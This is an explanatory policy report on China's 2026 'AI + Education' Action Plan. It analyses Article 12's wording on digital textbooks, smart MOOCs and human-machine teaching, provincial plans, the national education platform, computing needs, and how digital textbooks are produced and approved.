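# Digital textbooks, smart MOOCs and human-machine teaching in China's 2026 "AI + Education" plan

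## What the 2026 plan asks for and who carries it out

The "AI + Education" Action Plan is the Chinese government's policy for artificial intelligence in schools, vocational colleges and universities up to 2030. It covers teaching about AI, teaching with AI, university research, examinations and school administration. Five central bodies issued it in April 2026: the Ministry of Education, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. One sentence in Article 12 orders pilot work on digital textbooks, a new generation of open online courses, and new ways for teachers and AI systems to teach together.

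Accounts differ on the plan's date because the document has three. According to a July 2026 translation of the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan is dated 2 April, and the ministry generated the web document on 8 April and posted the text on 10 April. Caixin's *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) gives 8 April as the day of issue. It is safest to cite the Chinese original, 教育部 (2026), by its reference number, 教科信〔2026〕1号.

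The goals for 2030 are broad and have no numerical targets. By then, the five bodies want deep integration between AI and education to have "basically" taken shape, with AI courses at every stage of schooling and for the general public. They also want systemic change in teaching, research and administration, a stock of AI uses that other places can copy, and Chinese influence in the field that ranks among the world's highest. The State Council, China's cabinet, did set numerical targets in its 2025 opinions on "AI+", which the five bodies cite as part of their mandate. It wanted adoption of new-generation devices and software agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

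The plan has six parts. Part I contains the goals, and sixteen numbered articles fill the next four:

- Part II (Articles 1–5): AI courses for pupils, students and the public, and AI training for teachers.
- Part III (Articles 6–9): uses of AI in learning, teaching, administration and research.
- Part IV (Articles 10–12): the "foundational environment", meaning computing power, data, models, platforms and learning spaces.
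- Part V (Articles 13–16): research, funding and standards, international cooperation, and safety.

Digital textbooks and online courses appear in Part IV of the plan, alongside computing power, and the drafters treat them as things to build first and teach with afterwards. Part VI assigns the work.

### Article 12, phrase by phrase

A MOOC, or massive open online course, is a course of videos, tests and forums open to very large numbers of learners. A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text, and it is the technology behind chatbots. An education model is a language model trained or adapted for teaching. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as marking homework and then choosing exercises. A knowledge graph is a map of the concepts in a course and the links between them (for example, fractions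 come before ratios), and a program can use it to decide what a learner sees next.

Article 12 opens with "future" classrooms, schools, learning centres and practical training centres, which are meant to carry AI over the "last mile" into daily use. A passage on university disciplines follows, and then a sentence with six instructions: develop digital textbooks as a pilot, launch a new generation of smart MOOCs, deepen work on virtual simulation experiments, enrich the forms of digital resources, build immersive teaching spaces, and build new models of human-machine teaching. The rest of the article covers smart devices in class, student profiles based on their data, and project-based learning with education models and agents.

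The plan uses different verbs for different tasks, which matters to anyone who has to report on the work. For digital textbooks the verb is 试点研发, "develop on a pilot basis", an order to make some and try them. It does not require schools to adopt them or replace print, and a few titles in a few places would satisfy it. The CSET translation uses "digital teaching materials" because 教材 can have that wider sense, but a reader who relies on the English could conclude that any set of slides counts. 数字教材 ordinarily means a digital textbook, and textbooks in China have to pass a review that slides do not.

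For smart MOOCs, the plan uses the verb 推出 ("launch" or "bring out") without "pilot" before it, so courses have to be released publicly. It is unclear how much a course must change to count as "new generation". A university could plausibly use the label for a ten-year-old lecture series with an added chatbot, or for a course completely rebuilt around a knowledge graph.

For human-machine teaching, Article 12 uses the firmest-sounding verb, "build" (构建), but the vaguest object, "new models". Article 7 comes closest to defining these models. Before a lesson, AI systems are to help teachers analyse where their pupils stand, generate materials in several media, improve the lesson plan and simulate the lesson. During the lesson, the systems "participate" in the teaching and run interactive virtual experiments. Afterwards, they help with marking, questions and tutoring, and analyse the lesson so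 that teachers can improve. However, Article 7 uses a weaker verb for such models, "explore" (探索).

The Chinese sentence in Article 12 also has no subject, so it does not specify who develops the textbooks or launches the courses. Article 10, by contrast, specifies that the state organises the development of education models. English needs a subject or a passive, so the translation repeatedly uses "shall be", which makes it read more like a statute than the original does.

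### What the text leaves out

The plan gives no numbers for textbooks, courses, lessons or pilot schools. The five bodies name no subjects or age groups for the textbook pilot and set aside no budget for any of the three items. Article 14 only encourages, in general terms, buying services and combining public and private funds. The only deadline is 2030, for the plan as a whole. The plan includes no test for whether a pilot has succeeded and defines none of the three terms.

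Some of this vagueness is defensible. According to 环球网's *基础教育如何拥抱智能时代* (2026), Li Ming, who heads the planning division of the ministry's textbook bureau, told an education research conference in April that the 2022 curriculum standard for information technology included AI and seemed up to date at the time. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards, DeepSeek made its breakthrough in 2025, and Li felt the standard needed revising again. If the ministry had fixed the features of a smart MOOC in April 2026, they would probably be outdated by 2028. This is a good reason to leave out technical specifications, but a much weaker one for leaving out counts and success criteria, which do not go out of date when a new model appears.

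Summaries tend to make the plan sound stricter than it is. *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, states that universities are "required" to make AI a basic course, but the Chinese verb is 推动, "promote", which CSET's translators render as "efforts shall be made". CSET's introductory note errs in a different way by listing "classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among the plan's aims. The word "surveillance" is CSET's, though it may well apply. The articles provide for analysing teaching behaviour to help teachers improve and, separately, for processing monitoring data to keep campuses safe.

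Article 2 calls for course materials about AI, written for each group of university subjects, and these may be ordinary printed books. A province or university that reports new "AI textbooks" may therefore have carried out Article 2 without doing anything under Article 12.

### From notice to action

The plan is a notice (通知), a document that ministries use to direct the offices below them. In a covering line, the issuing ministries ask recipients to implement it conscientiously. The plan is not a law or a ministerial regulation. It contains no penalties and creates no rights that schools or parents could enforce in court.

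Under Part VI of the plan, education departments coordinate the work, development and reform departments support projects that meet their requirements, and science departments steer research. The industry and data authorities provide policy support and promote open source and data exchange. Localities and schools must include "AI + Education" in their development plans and write implementation plans that suit their circumstances. The ministry continues its pilots, trains administrators, sets up supervision that draws on usage data, and publicises good examples.

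Officials also carry out the plan by publicising examples. The education department of Fujian province, 福建省教育厅 (2026), cited the action plan when it invited cities, universities and schools to submit model cases of AI in education. It asks for data-backed cases from real settings that others can copy. The topics it lists include lesson preparation, classroom interaction, homework at several levels of difficulty, and recommended learning paths. Collecting cases is an easy way to find out what schools are doing, but it reveals little about what fails because schools choose what to send in.

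Much of the plan's force comes from related policy documents. The Ministry of Education began an "AI-enabled education" initiative in 2024, and Part VI of the plan orders its pilots to go deeper. That November, the ministry's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education on Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education* (2024) set the aim of making AI lessons "basically universal" in primary and secondary schools by 2030. In April 2025 the ministry and eight other departments issued opinions on digitalisation. *教育改革资讯* (2026), a digest from Shandong's education research institute (山东省教育科学研究院), lists their five headings as the national platform, AI in educational change, international influence, supporting conditions and security. The State Council's "AI+" opinions followed later in 2025. 环球网 reported that Min Weifang, a Peking University professor with nearly fifty years in education,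 told the April conference that no other technology had ever prompted such a series of national documents.

The action plan and the State Council's later five-year plan for education both name as their basis a 2025 outline for making China an "education powerhouse" by 2035. The State Council signed the five-year plan, 国发〔2026〕19号, on 22 June 2026 and published it a week later. The plan has 23 main tasks and 15 major projects, and the ministry must build a system to monitor its progress, according to 新华网's *国务院印发《教育发展“十五五”规划》* (2026). Its one paragraph on "AI + Education" requires officials to carry out the action, strengthen the national platform (Smart Education of China, the state's free online learning service), and research "new teaching models" (国务院, 2026).

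Neither digital textbooks nor MOOCs appear in that document by name. It restates that textbook-making is a matter of state authority and calls for better rules on managing textbooks. So the State Council has backed the action in general but has not adopted Article 12's three items as its own targets. Its general backing still matters because it addresses provincial governments directly. The platform gets more specific support. *一份文件讲清教育未来五年要怎么变* (杨, 2026) describes an upgrade programme for "three platforms and one centre": the public learning platform, an administrative platform, a computing service and a data centre.

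Teachers are the other area where a national follow-up is under way. At a news conference on 4 September, Wang Lei, director of the ministry's department for teachers, announced an "AI + teacher development" action and AI literacy training for every teacher (程, 2026, *教育部：将实施“人工智能+教师发展”行动*). Training is a precondition for human-machine teaching, but it is little evidence that such teaching then takes place.

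### What four provinces have promised

Between June and November 2026, the press reported on implementation plans from Heilongjiang in the north-east, Yunnan in the south-west, Gansu in the north-west and Hunan in central China. The table shows how those reports cover the three items. Press reports are selective, so a plan may include an item even if its cell is empty.

| Province | Digital textbooks | Smart MOOCs | Human-machine teaching |
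|---|---|---|---|
| Heilongjiang (June) | None named; "digital education resources" to keep growing by 2027 | None named | AI in routine use in education by 2027 |
| Yunnan (August) | None named | None named | None named |
| Gansu (September) | None named; a curriculum and textbook system for AI as a subject by 2028 | About 200 provincial "smart courses" at universities by 2030 | "Basically" full coverage of teachers by 2030 |
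| Hunan (November) | None named | None named; a series of online AI courses open to the public | A "teacher–student–machine" model; AI "dual-teacher" classes to be explored |

Heilongjiang's goals repeat much of the national wording for 2030 and add an intermediate date, according to a brief account on the technology news site 钛媒体, *《黑龙江省推进“人工智能+教育”行动方案》出台*. Yunnan sets numerical targets. In *云南将定向培养人工智能通识教育师资*, the *China Education Daily* reporter 李 (2026) lists one AI lesson a week in grades four and seven, at least eight class hours a year in the other grades, about 100 key teachers of AI, and more than 50 virtual simulation training bases. The training bases relate to Article 12's instruction on simulation. The other targets are part of the drive to teach AI as a subject, where class hours are easy to count.

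Hunan's plan has 18 tasks and was issued by five provincial departments that mirror the five central ones. It adds AI to lessons as a third party alongside teacher and pupils, and says the province will "explore" dual-teacher classes, in which an AI system acts as the second teacher. 沈 (2026), in *18项任务划重点！未来五年湖南将这样推进“人工智能+教育”*, also reports that AI use now has its own category in the provincial teaching awards, which could give teachers an incentive to adopt it. The closest item to a MOOC in the plan is a set of open online courses, but these are meant to spread AI literacy, and the report does not indicate that AI runs them.

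Gansu has gone furthest. In January, three months before the national plan, 曾 (2026) reported in *甘肃着力推进中小学人工智能教育* that the province already had a plan for AI in its schools, including 30 provincial centres for AI education. Gansu's new plan also covers universities and vocational colleges. 尹 (2026) reports in *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划* that human-machine teaching should cover basically all of the province's teachers by 2030, and that at least 10,000 young teachers a year are to go through an online AI "diagnosis" of their classroom skills.

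The commitment to human-machine teaching is thus stronger at lower levels of government. The State Council wants research on new teaching models, the five central bodies want to explore them in one article and build them in another, and Gansu wants nearly every teacher using them within four years. Gansu's target is easy to meet without a definition, because a teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson outline once a term might count, as might one who teaches beside an AI tutor every day. Beijing has reported a similarly unclear figure. The head of its education commission put the adoption rate of AI across the city's schools at 87.7% by the end of 2025, but the China Daily article reporting this does not explain what a school had to do to count as an adopter.

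Digital textbooks, by contrast, do not appear in any of the four reports. The most likely reason is that provinces do not see it as their role to introduce them. If textbook-making is a matter of state authority, a provincial education department has good reason to wait for the ministry to choose the subjects, publishers and pilot schools, and to focus on class hours and teacher training in the meantime.

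## Setting up the shared computing, data, models and national platform

A textbook with an AI assistant, or a course that adapts to each learner, needs a model to generate text, material for the model to draw on, and computers that can run it fast enough for classroom use. A province can add an AI lesson to the timetable with the teachers and computers it already has. Articles 10 and 11 of the action plan cover the shared resources that the textbooks and courses need. The national platform already carries AI tools and agents, but public statements up to September 2026 still describe the national computing service and the pilot base as work to be done.

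### Five parts, from computing to agents

Each part depends on the ones before it, roughly in the order in which the two articles list them.

**Computing.** Article 10 orders a national computing service for education, which would mainly share machines that already exist. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners want the China Education and Research Network (CERNET), the academic network that links China's universities, to connect national computing centres, companies and universities. The service would combine supercomputers, ordinary servers and machines with AI chips, so a college without AI chips could send its work to a site with spare capacity. The plan also encourages provinces to use the country's general computing network, so they need not wait for the new service.

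The service still needs work. In *建强用好国家平台，推进教育数智化变革*, 曹 (2026) lists the "three platforms and one centre", which include the service, among the most urgent tasks in September. 曹, who directs the digital education institute at the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, gives no capacity or opening date.

A corpus is a large, organised body of text used to train or test a model. Article 10 calls for national corpora in fields such as ideological and political education, the academic disciplines and research, and encourages localities and universities to add specialised datasets. It does not mention marked homework or pupils' typical mistakes, which would be very useful to developers of AI tutors. The State Council's five-year plan for education also orders "new-type" national corpora. The order comes right after a sentence about digital Chinese, so it may refer more to general language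 collections than to teaching material.

The plan calls for strengthening the National Education Big Data Center, which is already named in policy. The centre is meant to link data across departments, regions and platforms, with updates from platforms, journals and devices. Those links are hard to make. In an interview, Fan Xianrui, a vice-president of the Open University of China, described barriers between departments and between data holders as a present problem for adult education. The interview is in *2026 世界数字教育大会资料汇编* (2026), the papers of the May 2026 World Digital Education Conference, which Beijing Normal University's Smart Learning Institute helped compile.

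The state is to organise education models that cover the different stages of schooling. Developers must strengthen the models' reasoning, security, ethics and "value alignment", which here means keeping their output in line with approved values. Localities and universities would then build applications on these models.

The Chinese term for the plan's pilot base, 中试基地, comes from industry. 中试 is the stage between laboratory and mass production, when a firm runs a process on a small scale to find out what goes wrong. CSET's translation, "Application Demonstration Base", loses that meaning, because a demonstration usually shows what already works. Under Article 11, the base would offer public goods such as maps of students' knowledge and abilities, so that small developers do not have to draw up their own. A separate assessment system would compare AI agents built for different users and situations,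 and the best would go onto the national platform, though the plan gives no criteria for choosing them.

On 10 April, Zhou Dawang, head of the ministry's department for science, technology and informatisation, told a press conference that the ministry was still planning such bases, according to 陈 (2026), *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*. In June the State Council ordered that a national base for education be built, but did not specify a site, a budget or a separate deadline.

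A robotics base in Hangzhou gives some idea of what this could look like. According to the conference papers, a centre built around it has 8,813 square metres of floor space, 136 robots and 40 demonstration settings, including farm work, logistics and power-line inspection. Unlike a robot, which can practise picking fruit in a hall, a tutoring agent has to be tried on pupils in real lessons. Neither article explains how schools would take part or who could stop a trial that was going badly.

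In practice, the ministry has worked in almost the opposite order. It chose models and put agents on the platform in 2025, before the shared computing service or the pilot base existed. This got tools to schools sooner, but those tools never went through the testing stage that the plan now prescribes.

### What the platform offers

The ministry launched version 2.0 of the national platform, the "intelligent" version, in 2025. It includes an "AI trial area" (AI试验场), where teachers and students can use various AI tools. The best-known agent is Yuxiaomiao (育小苗, roughly "raising seedlings"), a study companion for schoolchildren. Another, Kejiaohui (科交汇), matches university research with companies and has little to do with the three items in Article 12.

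*聚力数字赋能 共育时代新苗* (李萍, 2026), an enthusiastic account in the *China Education Daily*, gives the fullest description of the school tools. A teacher enters a topic and receives a structured lesson plan with suggestions for pupils at different levels. Other tools make animations, recommend material, and assemble exercises by topic and difficulty. Pupils can get help finding their weak points and practising English pronunciation. In August the schools platform had 19 AI tools connected directly and another 59 systems connected through local channels. Zhou said that Yuxiaomiao had effectively supported teaching suited to individual pupils, but 陈 reports no measurement of this.

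The upgrade announced at the May conference is easy to misread. It applied to the platform's international version, which received three new sections:

- a marketplace that matches suppliers of AI courses, textbooks, agents and teacher training with governments, schools and companies;
- a lifelong learning centre with courses in English, French and Brazilian Portuguese;
- a community for learners of Chinese, with a knowledge graph, a specialised corpus and a lesson-plan generator.

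This changes little for a school in Gansu. Smaller announcements at the same conference, of a set of AI tools for the schools platform and the first agents for higher education, matter more within China. The ministry had already set out a wider programme at its 2026 planning meeting. According to *six new AI education centres*, an English summary of that meeting, the ministry will upgrade or build centres for schools, lifelong learning, technology, international exchange, teachers and administration.

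On the open-source side, Tsinghua University set up the AI Open Alliance with other universities and leading companies, which supports the Qiwu learning community (启悟学习社区). Article 11 calls for communities of this kind to pool open courses, certify what members achieve, and let teachers and students build corpora, test models and create applications together. This could help adapt models to local needs, because a teacher who finds a model's explanation of fractions confusing could contribute a better one. The ministry's April account gives no figures for members or contributions, so it is hard to judge whether this happens.

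### The 37 models chosen in 2025

In 2025 the ministry ran a demonstration programme for education models and selected 23 made specifically for education and 14 for particular academic fields. 陈 reports these totals but does not name the models or their builders.

In *教育部首批生成式人工智能教育专用大模型建设项目*, Zhejiang Gongshang University (浙江工商大学) describes its business-studies model, 商学智脑 ("business brain"), as part of the ministry's first batch of education-specific generative models and the only one from Zhejiang province. This is probably the 2025 selection, but the university doesn't mention the year or the total of 23 that would confirm it. It cites 558T of specialised data, presumably terabytes, and claims marked gains in accuracy and speed without giving the results. The model covers trade, private business, financial technology and the digital economy, so "education-specific" models are not limited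 to those for schools.

Similar-sounding honours are easy to confuse. Central China Normal University's *“Shishuo Large Model” Selected as a Typical Case* (2026) is about a teacher-training model that the ministry's higher education department picked for its third batch of "AI + Higher Education" cases. The national higher-education platform promotes it, but that is a different list. Beijing Normal University and the education company TAL are testing a school model at more than 60 Beijing schools. It appears in the city's marketplace for AI applications, which is not evidence of national selection either. Anyone whose supplier claims to be "ministry-selected" should ask for the notice and check which list it belongs to.

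The number 23 also seems high for a plan that aims to avoid duplicated work. Chinese schooling has perhaps half a dozen stages from kindergarten to university, so the state would need far fewer models if it wanted one shared model for each. The selection looks more like a contest among builders that might later produce a smaller number of common models.

### What the user counts measure

The platform publishes large figures that differ in scope. *Chinese e-platform pushing AI education globally* (Zou, 2026) gives figures for the whole platform from a ministry news conference. 李萍 covers only the part for primary and secondary schools.

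| What is counted | Figure | Part of the platform | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits since launch | Over 72.6 billion | Whole | January 2026 |
| Average visits a day | About 52 million | Whole | January 2026 |
| Users | Over 178 million | Whole | January 2026 |
| Vocational courses | Over 12,500 | Vocational | January 2026 |
| Higher education courses | About 145,000 | Higher education | January 2026 |
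| School resources | Over 130,000, later over 140,000 | Schools | January and August 2026 |
| Schools connected | Nearly 228,000 | Schools | August 2026 |
| Teachers | Over 25.26 million | Schools | August 2026 |
| Students and other learners | 109 million | Schools | August 2026 |

The number of visits is a poor measure of learning. A teacher may generate one visit by showing a video to forty children and ten by repeatedly reloading a page. The total does not distinguish pupils from adults, lessons from downloads, or AI tools from scanned textbooks, and it does not show whether anyone finished what they opened.

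The daily average of 52 million visits is almost certainly an average since the platform opened in March 2022. Dividing the 72.6 billion total visits by 52 million gives about 1,400 days, or a little under four years. The average therefore cannot show whether people used the platform more or less in late 2025 than in 2022.

China has only about 19 million full-time teachers at all levels, including universities, so the figure of over 25 million teachers must include other people, old accounts or duplicates. The published totals also don't show how many pupils and teachers used a particular tool in a given week, or how many used it again the week after, which one would want to know when judging whether AI tools have reached classrooms.

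### How much computing would pupils need?

A rough estimate helps to show what the national computing service would be for. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that are often one or two Chinese characters long. Suppose that:

- China has 220 million school pupils;
- 10% of them use an AI tutor on a given school day;
- each has one exchange, a short question and a short answer;
- the answer is 300 tokens long, about a paragraph;
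- half of the exchanges fall within two hours in the evening;
- one AI chip, serving many pupils at once, writes 2,000 tokens a second.

That gives 22 million exchanges and 6.6 billion tokens of output a day. In the busy two hours the system has to generate 3.3 billion tokens, or about 458,000 a second, which takes around 230 chips. Doubling this to provide spare capacity and process the questions gives fewer than 500 chips, which would fit comfortably in one data centre.

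The answer depends heavily on output length. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which can easily make the output ten times as long. The chip numbers below cover the evening peak but not the spare capacity.

| Share of pupils | Exchanges a day | Output at 300 tokens each | Output at 3,000 tokens each | Chips at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 million | 0.66 billion | 6.6 billion | 23 to 230 |
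| 10% | 22 million | 6.6 billion | 66 billion | 230 to 2,300 |
| 50% | 110 million | 33 billion | 330 billion | 1,150 to 11,500 |
| 100% | 220 million | 66 billion | 660 billion | 2,300 to 23,000 |

The weakest assumption is the speed of the chip, which depends on the model and the hardware and could be several times too high or too low. The estimate also leaves out speech, images, video, long documents and the training of new models, any of which could need more computing than the short answers.

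Even so, short text answers alone hardly justify a national computing network. Heavier uses and university research, which Article 10 also covers, are stronger reasons to build one. Demand may limit simple tutoring more than computing capacity does. Twenty-two million exchanges a day would equal about 42% of the whole platform's average daily visits. If 10% of the 109 million learners on the schools platform took part instead, they would generate 10.9 million exchanges and about 3.3 billion tokens.

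### One national base or many local ones

The reason Article 10 gives for national models is that they should "effectively avoid resource waste and low-level redundant development". This makes economic sense, because developing and testing a model costs much the same whether one county uses it or a thousand do, and a poor county could not pay for its own. 曹 makes a similar point about teaching, noting that remote rural schools without music and art teachers can use recorded lessons from the national platform.

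Shanghai shows the duplication that the ministry has in mind. The city has its own AI education platform, with cloud computing, classroom devices, training hardware and models, which it planned to offer to all its primary and secondary schools from September 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *全国首个国际智慧教育平台落地上海*. On 28 April, 18 days after the ministry published the action plan, the education institute of the city's Minhang district opened registration for a tender for a teaching-agent system. 上海工程技术大学, a local university, has also drawn up specifications for its own model base (*数字化校园 AI大模型智能基座与智慧应用子系统建设项目采购需求*). The university wants an assistant that marks homework and detects copying, a knowledge graph that recommends material, and an agent for supervision. Some of this has to connect to the university's own systems, but marking homework is much the same job everywhere.

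The ministry's own system is not unified either, so central sponsorship does not by itself prevent parallel building. The ministry's centre for school planning (教育部学校规划建设发展中心) has a project to build three models, for communications technology, smart manufacturing and digital design, at about 90 colleges. The project plan, *专业大模型（ICT/智能制造/数字文创）赋能AI+应用型大学建设项目方案*, names a private education company as partner and brings in several technology firms.

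The first argument against a single base is that it would be slow to change. A school that has bought access to a better model can switch to it in an afternoon, while a national service has to test and approve the change for everybody. The textbook official Li Ming has already described how quickly AI overtook a national curriculum standard. The platform may be having similar trouble. 郑 (2026), in *国家智慧教育平台全面深化应用试点推进会召开*, reports that at a July meeting with 21 pilot provinces, the ministry told officials to confront shared and "recurring" problems in how people use the platform, but does not name the problems, so they may have little to do with central control.

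The other objection is that a central system may not fit local needs. Xiong Zhang, a Beihang University professor who led the group behind the compulsory-school information technology standard, argued in the conference papers that companies must adapt AI products to each locality and school. Differences between textbooks are a good reason to do so. The platform's lesson resources cover 76 textbook editions in 702 volumes, and a tutor that explains a topic in the order of one edition may confuse a class that uses another. However, the objection holds only if the central system cannot store such differences. A national tool could include a simple setting for choosing the right textbook, but adapting to a dialect, a local industry or a shortage of devices may require more than a setting.

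Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, has tried to combine the two, as its education department describes in 宁夏回族自治区教育厅 (2026), *人人可享，处处可达！*. Teachers and pupils use one account for the regional and national platforms, and resources, applications and data move between them in both directions. The region gives extra support to counties where use is low and sets research tasks for those further ahead. It has also built its own study companion, Ningxiaobao, and assistants for lesson preparation and marking on top of the shared platform.

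This looks like the division of labour that the plan describes, with common foundations and local applications, but none of the companion's listed features is specific to Ningxia. They are spoken-language practice, a digital human that helps with study, psychological support and an adaptive learning path. The department reports more than 9.6 million uses by students, which again is not the number of students who used it. It does not compare the companion with Yuxiaomiao, so it is unclear whether the region's government paid for a better tutor or only for a second one.

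## Making and approving a digital textbook

Ningxia could build its own study companion and offer it to local schools, but it could not do the same with a digital mathematics textbook, because school textbooks need official approval. Beijing's *北京市中小学教材管理办法*, which applies the ministry's national rules in the capital, prohibits anyone from publishing or choosing a school textbook without that approval.

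The China Audio-video and Digital Publishing Association, an industry body, uses a strict definition in its draft standard for universities, *高等教育数字教材出版业务流程* (2025). A digital textbook is a digital publication with a Chinese book number, written, reviewed and packaged under the state's textbook and publishing rules, so a course website does not count. The association's draft for schools, *中小学数字教材制作技术规范* (2025), defines a digital textbook more loosely, as an e-book based on the curriculum, with "related resources" and "auxiliary tools". An AI assistant could be one of those tools, but the draft does not address whether it would then need approval along with the book.

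### From page copy to AI-assisted book

In *人工智能背景下出版社数字教材的建设逻辑与实践路径* (2026), 陈永刚 of the People's Medical Publishing House names four stages in the development of digital textbooks: clone, companion, fusion and intelligent.

| Stage | What the reader gets | What reviewers have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | The printed pages on a screen | Whether the copy matches the approved print |
| Companion | The pages plus separate audio, video or exercises | The pages and a fixed list of files |
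| Fusion | Text, media and exercises designed together | All the content and the interactive parts |
| Intelligent | A book that recommends material or answers questions | The content, the rules for recommending it, and answers that the assistant has yet to write |

Others count the generations differently. *教育数字化转型视域下的新型教材建设* goes from print to electronic, digital and "new-type" textbooks, while the makers of a university textbook on tea call their AI-assisted book "third generation". Pilots should therefore be judged by the functions of the book, not its generation number.

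The association's school draft mostly covers the early stages. Technicians remove the printer's marks from the page files, join the cover to the text, and add a blank page where needed so that the digital and print editions have the same number of pages. This is sensible when some pupils in a class use paper. But the draft also recommends progress tracking, links between related concepts and analysis of pupils' learning behaviour, which are features of a much later kind of book.

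### One chapter, from outline to release

*基于知识图谱的《中国茶文化与茶健康》数字教材建设* (2026) describes a digital textbook, *Chinese Tea Culture and Tea Health*, that combines online course material with a knowledge graph, AI-assisted learning modules, and ideological and political content. A hypothetical chapter on how the same leaf can become either green or black tea shows how makers could produce such a book.

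A school publisher would normally start from an approved print text. A university publisher starts from a proposal that explains the reasons for the book and describes its author and readers. Under the association's university draft, the publisher weighs the proposal's cultural value, market, benefits and feasibility, then accepts it, returns it for changes or rejects it. The author and editor agree on an outline, and the author writes a sample. The editor checks the sample for ideology, language, logic and format before the author writes the rest.

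Next, the author splits the chapter into knowledge points, each small enough to test with a question or two:

1. Green and black tea come from the same plant species.
2. Fresh leaves contain catechins and an enzyme that can oxidise them.
3. Heating the leaves soon after picking disables the enzyme, which keeps green tea green.
4. Rolling the leaves breaks their cells and brings the enzyme into contact with the catechins.
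5. Oxidation turns catechins into the compounds that give black tea its colour.
6. Laboratory results on catechins do not by themselves show that tea prevents disease.

In the chapter's knowledge graph, point 2 leads to points 3 and 4, and point 4 leads to point 5. If a student cannot explain the colour of black tea, the program can follow the links backwards and offer a short exercise on the enzyme. The links must not form a loop, because the student would then need to know each point in the loop before learning the others.

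An author can check the 15 possible pairs among six points by hand in a few minutes, but a book with 300 points has 44,850 pairs. A language model can propose likely links for experts to check, though the experts may never notice a link that the model missed. *From Tools to Ecosystem* (2026) recommends connecting the textbook's graph to a graph of students' abilities. This would help distinguish a student who has forgotten what the enzyme does from one who cannot read a diagram.

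The author and editor then list the media they need. For the tea chapter, AI could draft an animation of a leaf cell breaking, narration for it and a set of practice questions. Authors may also write on a publisher's platform. Higher Education Press issued a manual for its authoring system in 2024, *数字教材“云创”平台使用手册*, which describes a writing module where authors fill in the cover, the introduction and the copyright page. 陈永刚 wants publishers to run the whole process on such platforms, from choosing topics to checking quality, with AI helping throughout.

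Experts have to correct the drafts because fluent writing can make some errors hard to see. For example, tea makers traditionally call the oxidation of black tea "fermentation". An AI-generated draft could easily attribute this process to microbes, as in yogurt, and include an animation of bacteria. A tea scientist would spot the mistake, but a proofreader would not. In *“AI+教材”:数智赋能医学专业课新形态教材探索* (2026), 胡浩, 王涛 and colleagues list distorted content among the risks of using AI in medical textbooks.

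Software can help find such errors. *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, presents a system that checks a PDF textbook for factual, technical and language errors and writes a report for human reviewers. This suits a finished chapter, whose text is the same for every reader.

The makers can now add the assistant, often using retrieval to limit it to the book. The program cuts the chapter into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the student's question, finds the closest passages and gives them to a language model, with an instruction to answer only from them. If no passage is close enough, the assistant should decline to answer. A strict cut-off makes it refuse reasonable questions in unusual wording, but loosening the cut-off lets it answer from barely relevant passages.

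Technical checks come next. The association's school draft sets minimum requirements for files, such as video of at least 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second. Font sizes and line spacing must follow a national standard for preventing short-sightedness. Inspectors check the design, the raw material, the assembled book and the package in turn, and return the book to whichever stage it fails. The requirement for packaging technology that shrinks files by more than half without loss looks impractical, because common video formats are already compressed and a book full of video would barely shrink.

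Under the university draft, the publisher reviews the manuscript and media three times and proofreads them three times. It then obtains a book number, tests and packages the book, and releases it on a platform it controls. Editors archive the proposal, contract and review opinions, and someone has to handle later revisions. The draft does not mention AI, and its eight stages include no steps for a knowledge graph or an AI assistant, so publishers would have no procedure for the newest part of the tea book.

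### Standards for schools and universities

The main national standards for school digital textbooks date from 2022. Xinhua's *China Releases National Standards for Digital Textbooks in Primary, Middle Schools* (2022) describes them as recommended standards, which publishers must follow only if a rule or contract requires it. The table also lists the newer drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
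|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41469-2022 | Descriptive data about school digital textbooks | Recommended national standard |
| GB/T 41470-2022 | Their quality and how to inspect it | Recommended national standard, in force since November 2022 |
| GB/T 41471-2022 | The basic process of publishing them | Recommended national standard, in force since November 2022 |
| JY/T 0650-2022 | Files on smart education platforms | Ministry standard, in force since 30 November 2022 |
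| Association draft for schools | Technical production | Draft for comment, July 2025 |
| Association drafts for universities | Publishing process, quality, platforms and content elements | Drafts for comment, December 2025 |

The association's work suggests that the 2022 series left much unspecified. In the drafters' note to the school standard (2025), a group led by a Guangdong publisher blames the lack of a unified technical standard for large differences in content, user experience and technology. The note to the university publishing standard (2025) describes confused workflows, uneven quality and poorly designed interactive features. The drafters want a new standard, and neither note gives a count of defective books, but publishers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own industry.

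Standards govern how a textbook is made, and schools may use it only after it is approved. The state controls textbooks most closely in morality and law, Chinese, and history, for which it compiles a single set. 教育部 (2024) reported that the National Textbook Committee had approved the revised textbooks in these three subjects before the ministry added them to the list for compulsory schooling. The same notice encourages large-print editions for pupils with poor sight. Publishers base these editions on the ordinary textbooks but still need approval before the editions can be listed.

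Approval also covers more than the printed textbook. In Beijing, audio, video, atlases and activity books count as textbook material if they form part of the textbook's content. Shanghai adds exercises to this list and brings textbooks that schools write for their own courses under textbook management, according to its education commission's *上海市中小学教材管理实施细则* (2021). The clause on exercises could affect developers who plan to have AI write new exercises for each pupil.

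The ministry has separate rules for putting material online, and passing a content review under them does not make a resource an approved textbook. Its *国家智慧教育平台数字教育资源内容审核规范（试行）* (2022) covers digital textbooks, courses and virtual experiments on platforms connected to the national one. Whoever manages the material or puts it online is responsible for its content, and the head of the relevant department has primary responsibility. Beijing's version, *北京市数字教育资源内容审核实施办法*, allows the review to be done by an expert committee or a specialist body, with members who know the subject, curriculum, teaching and technology.

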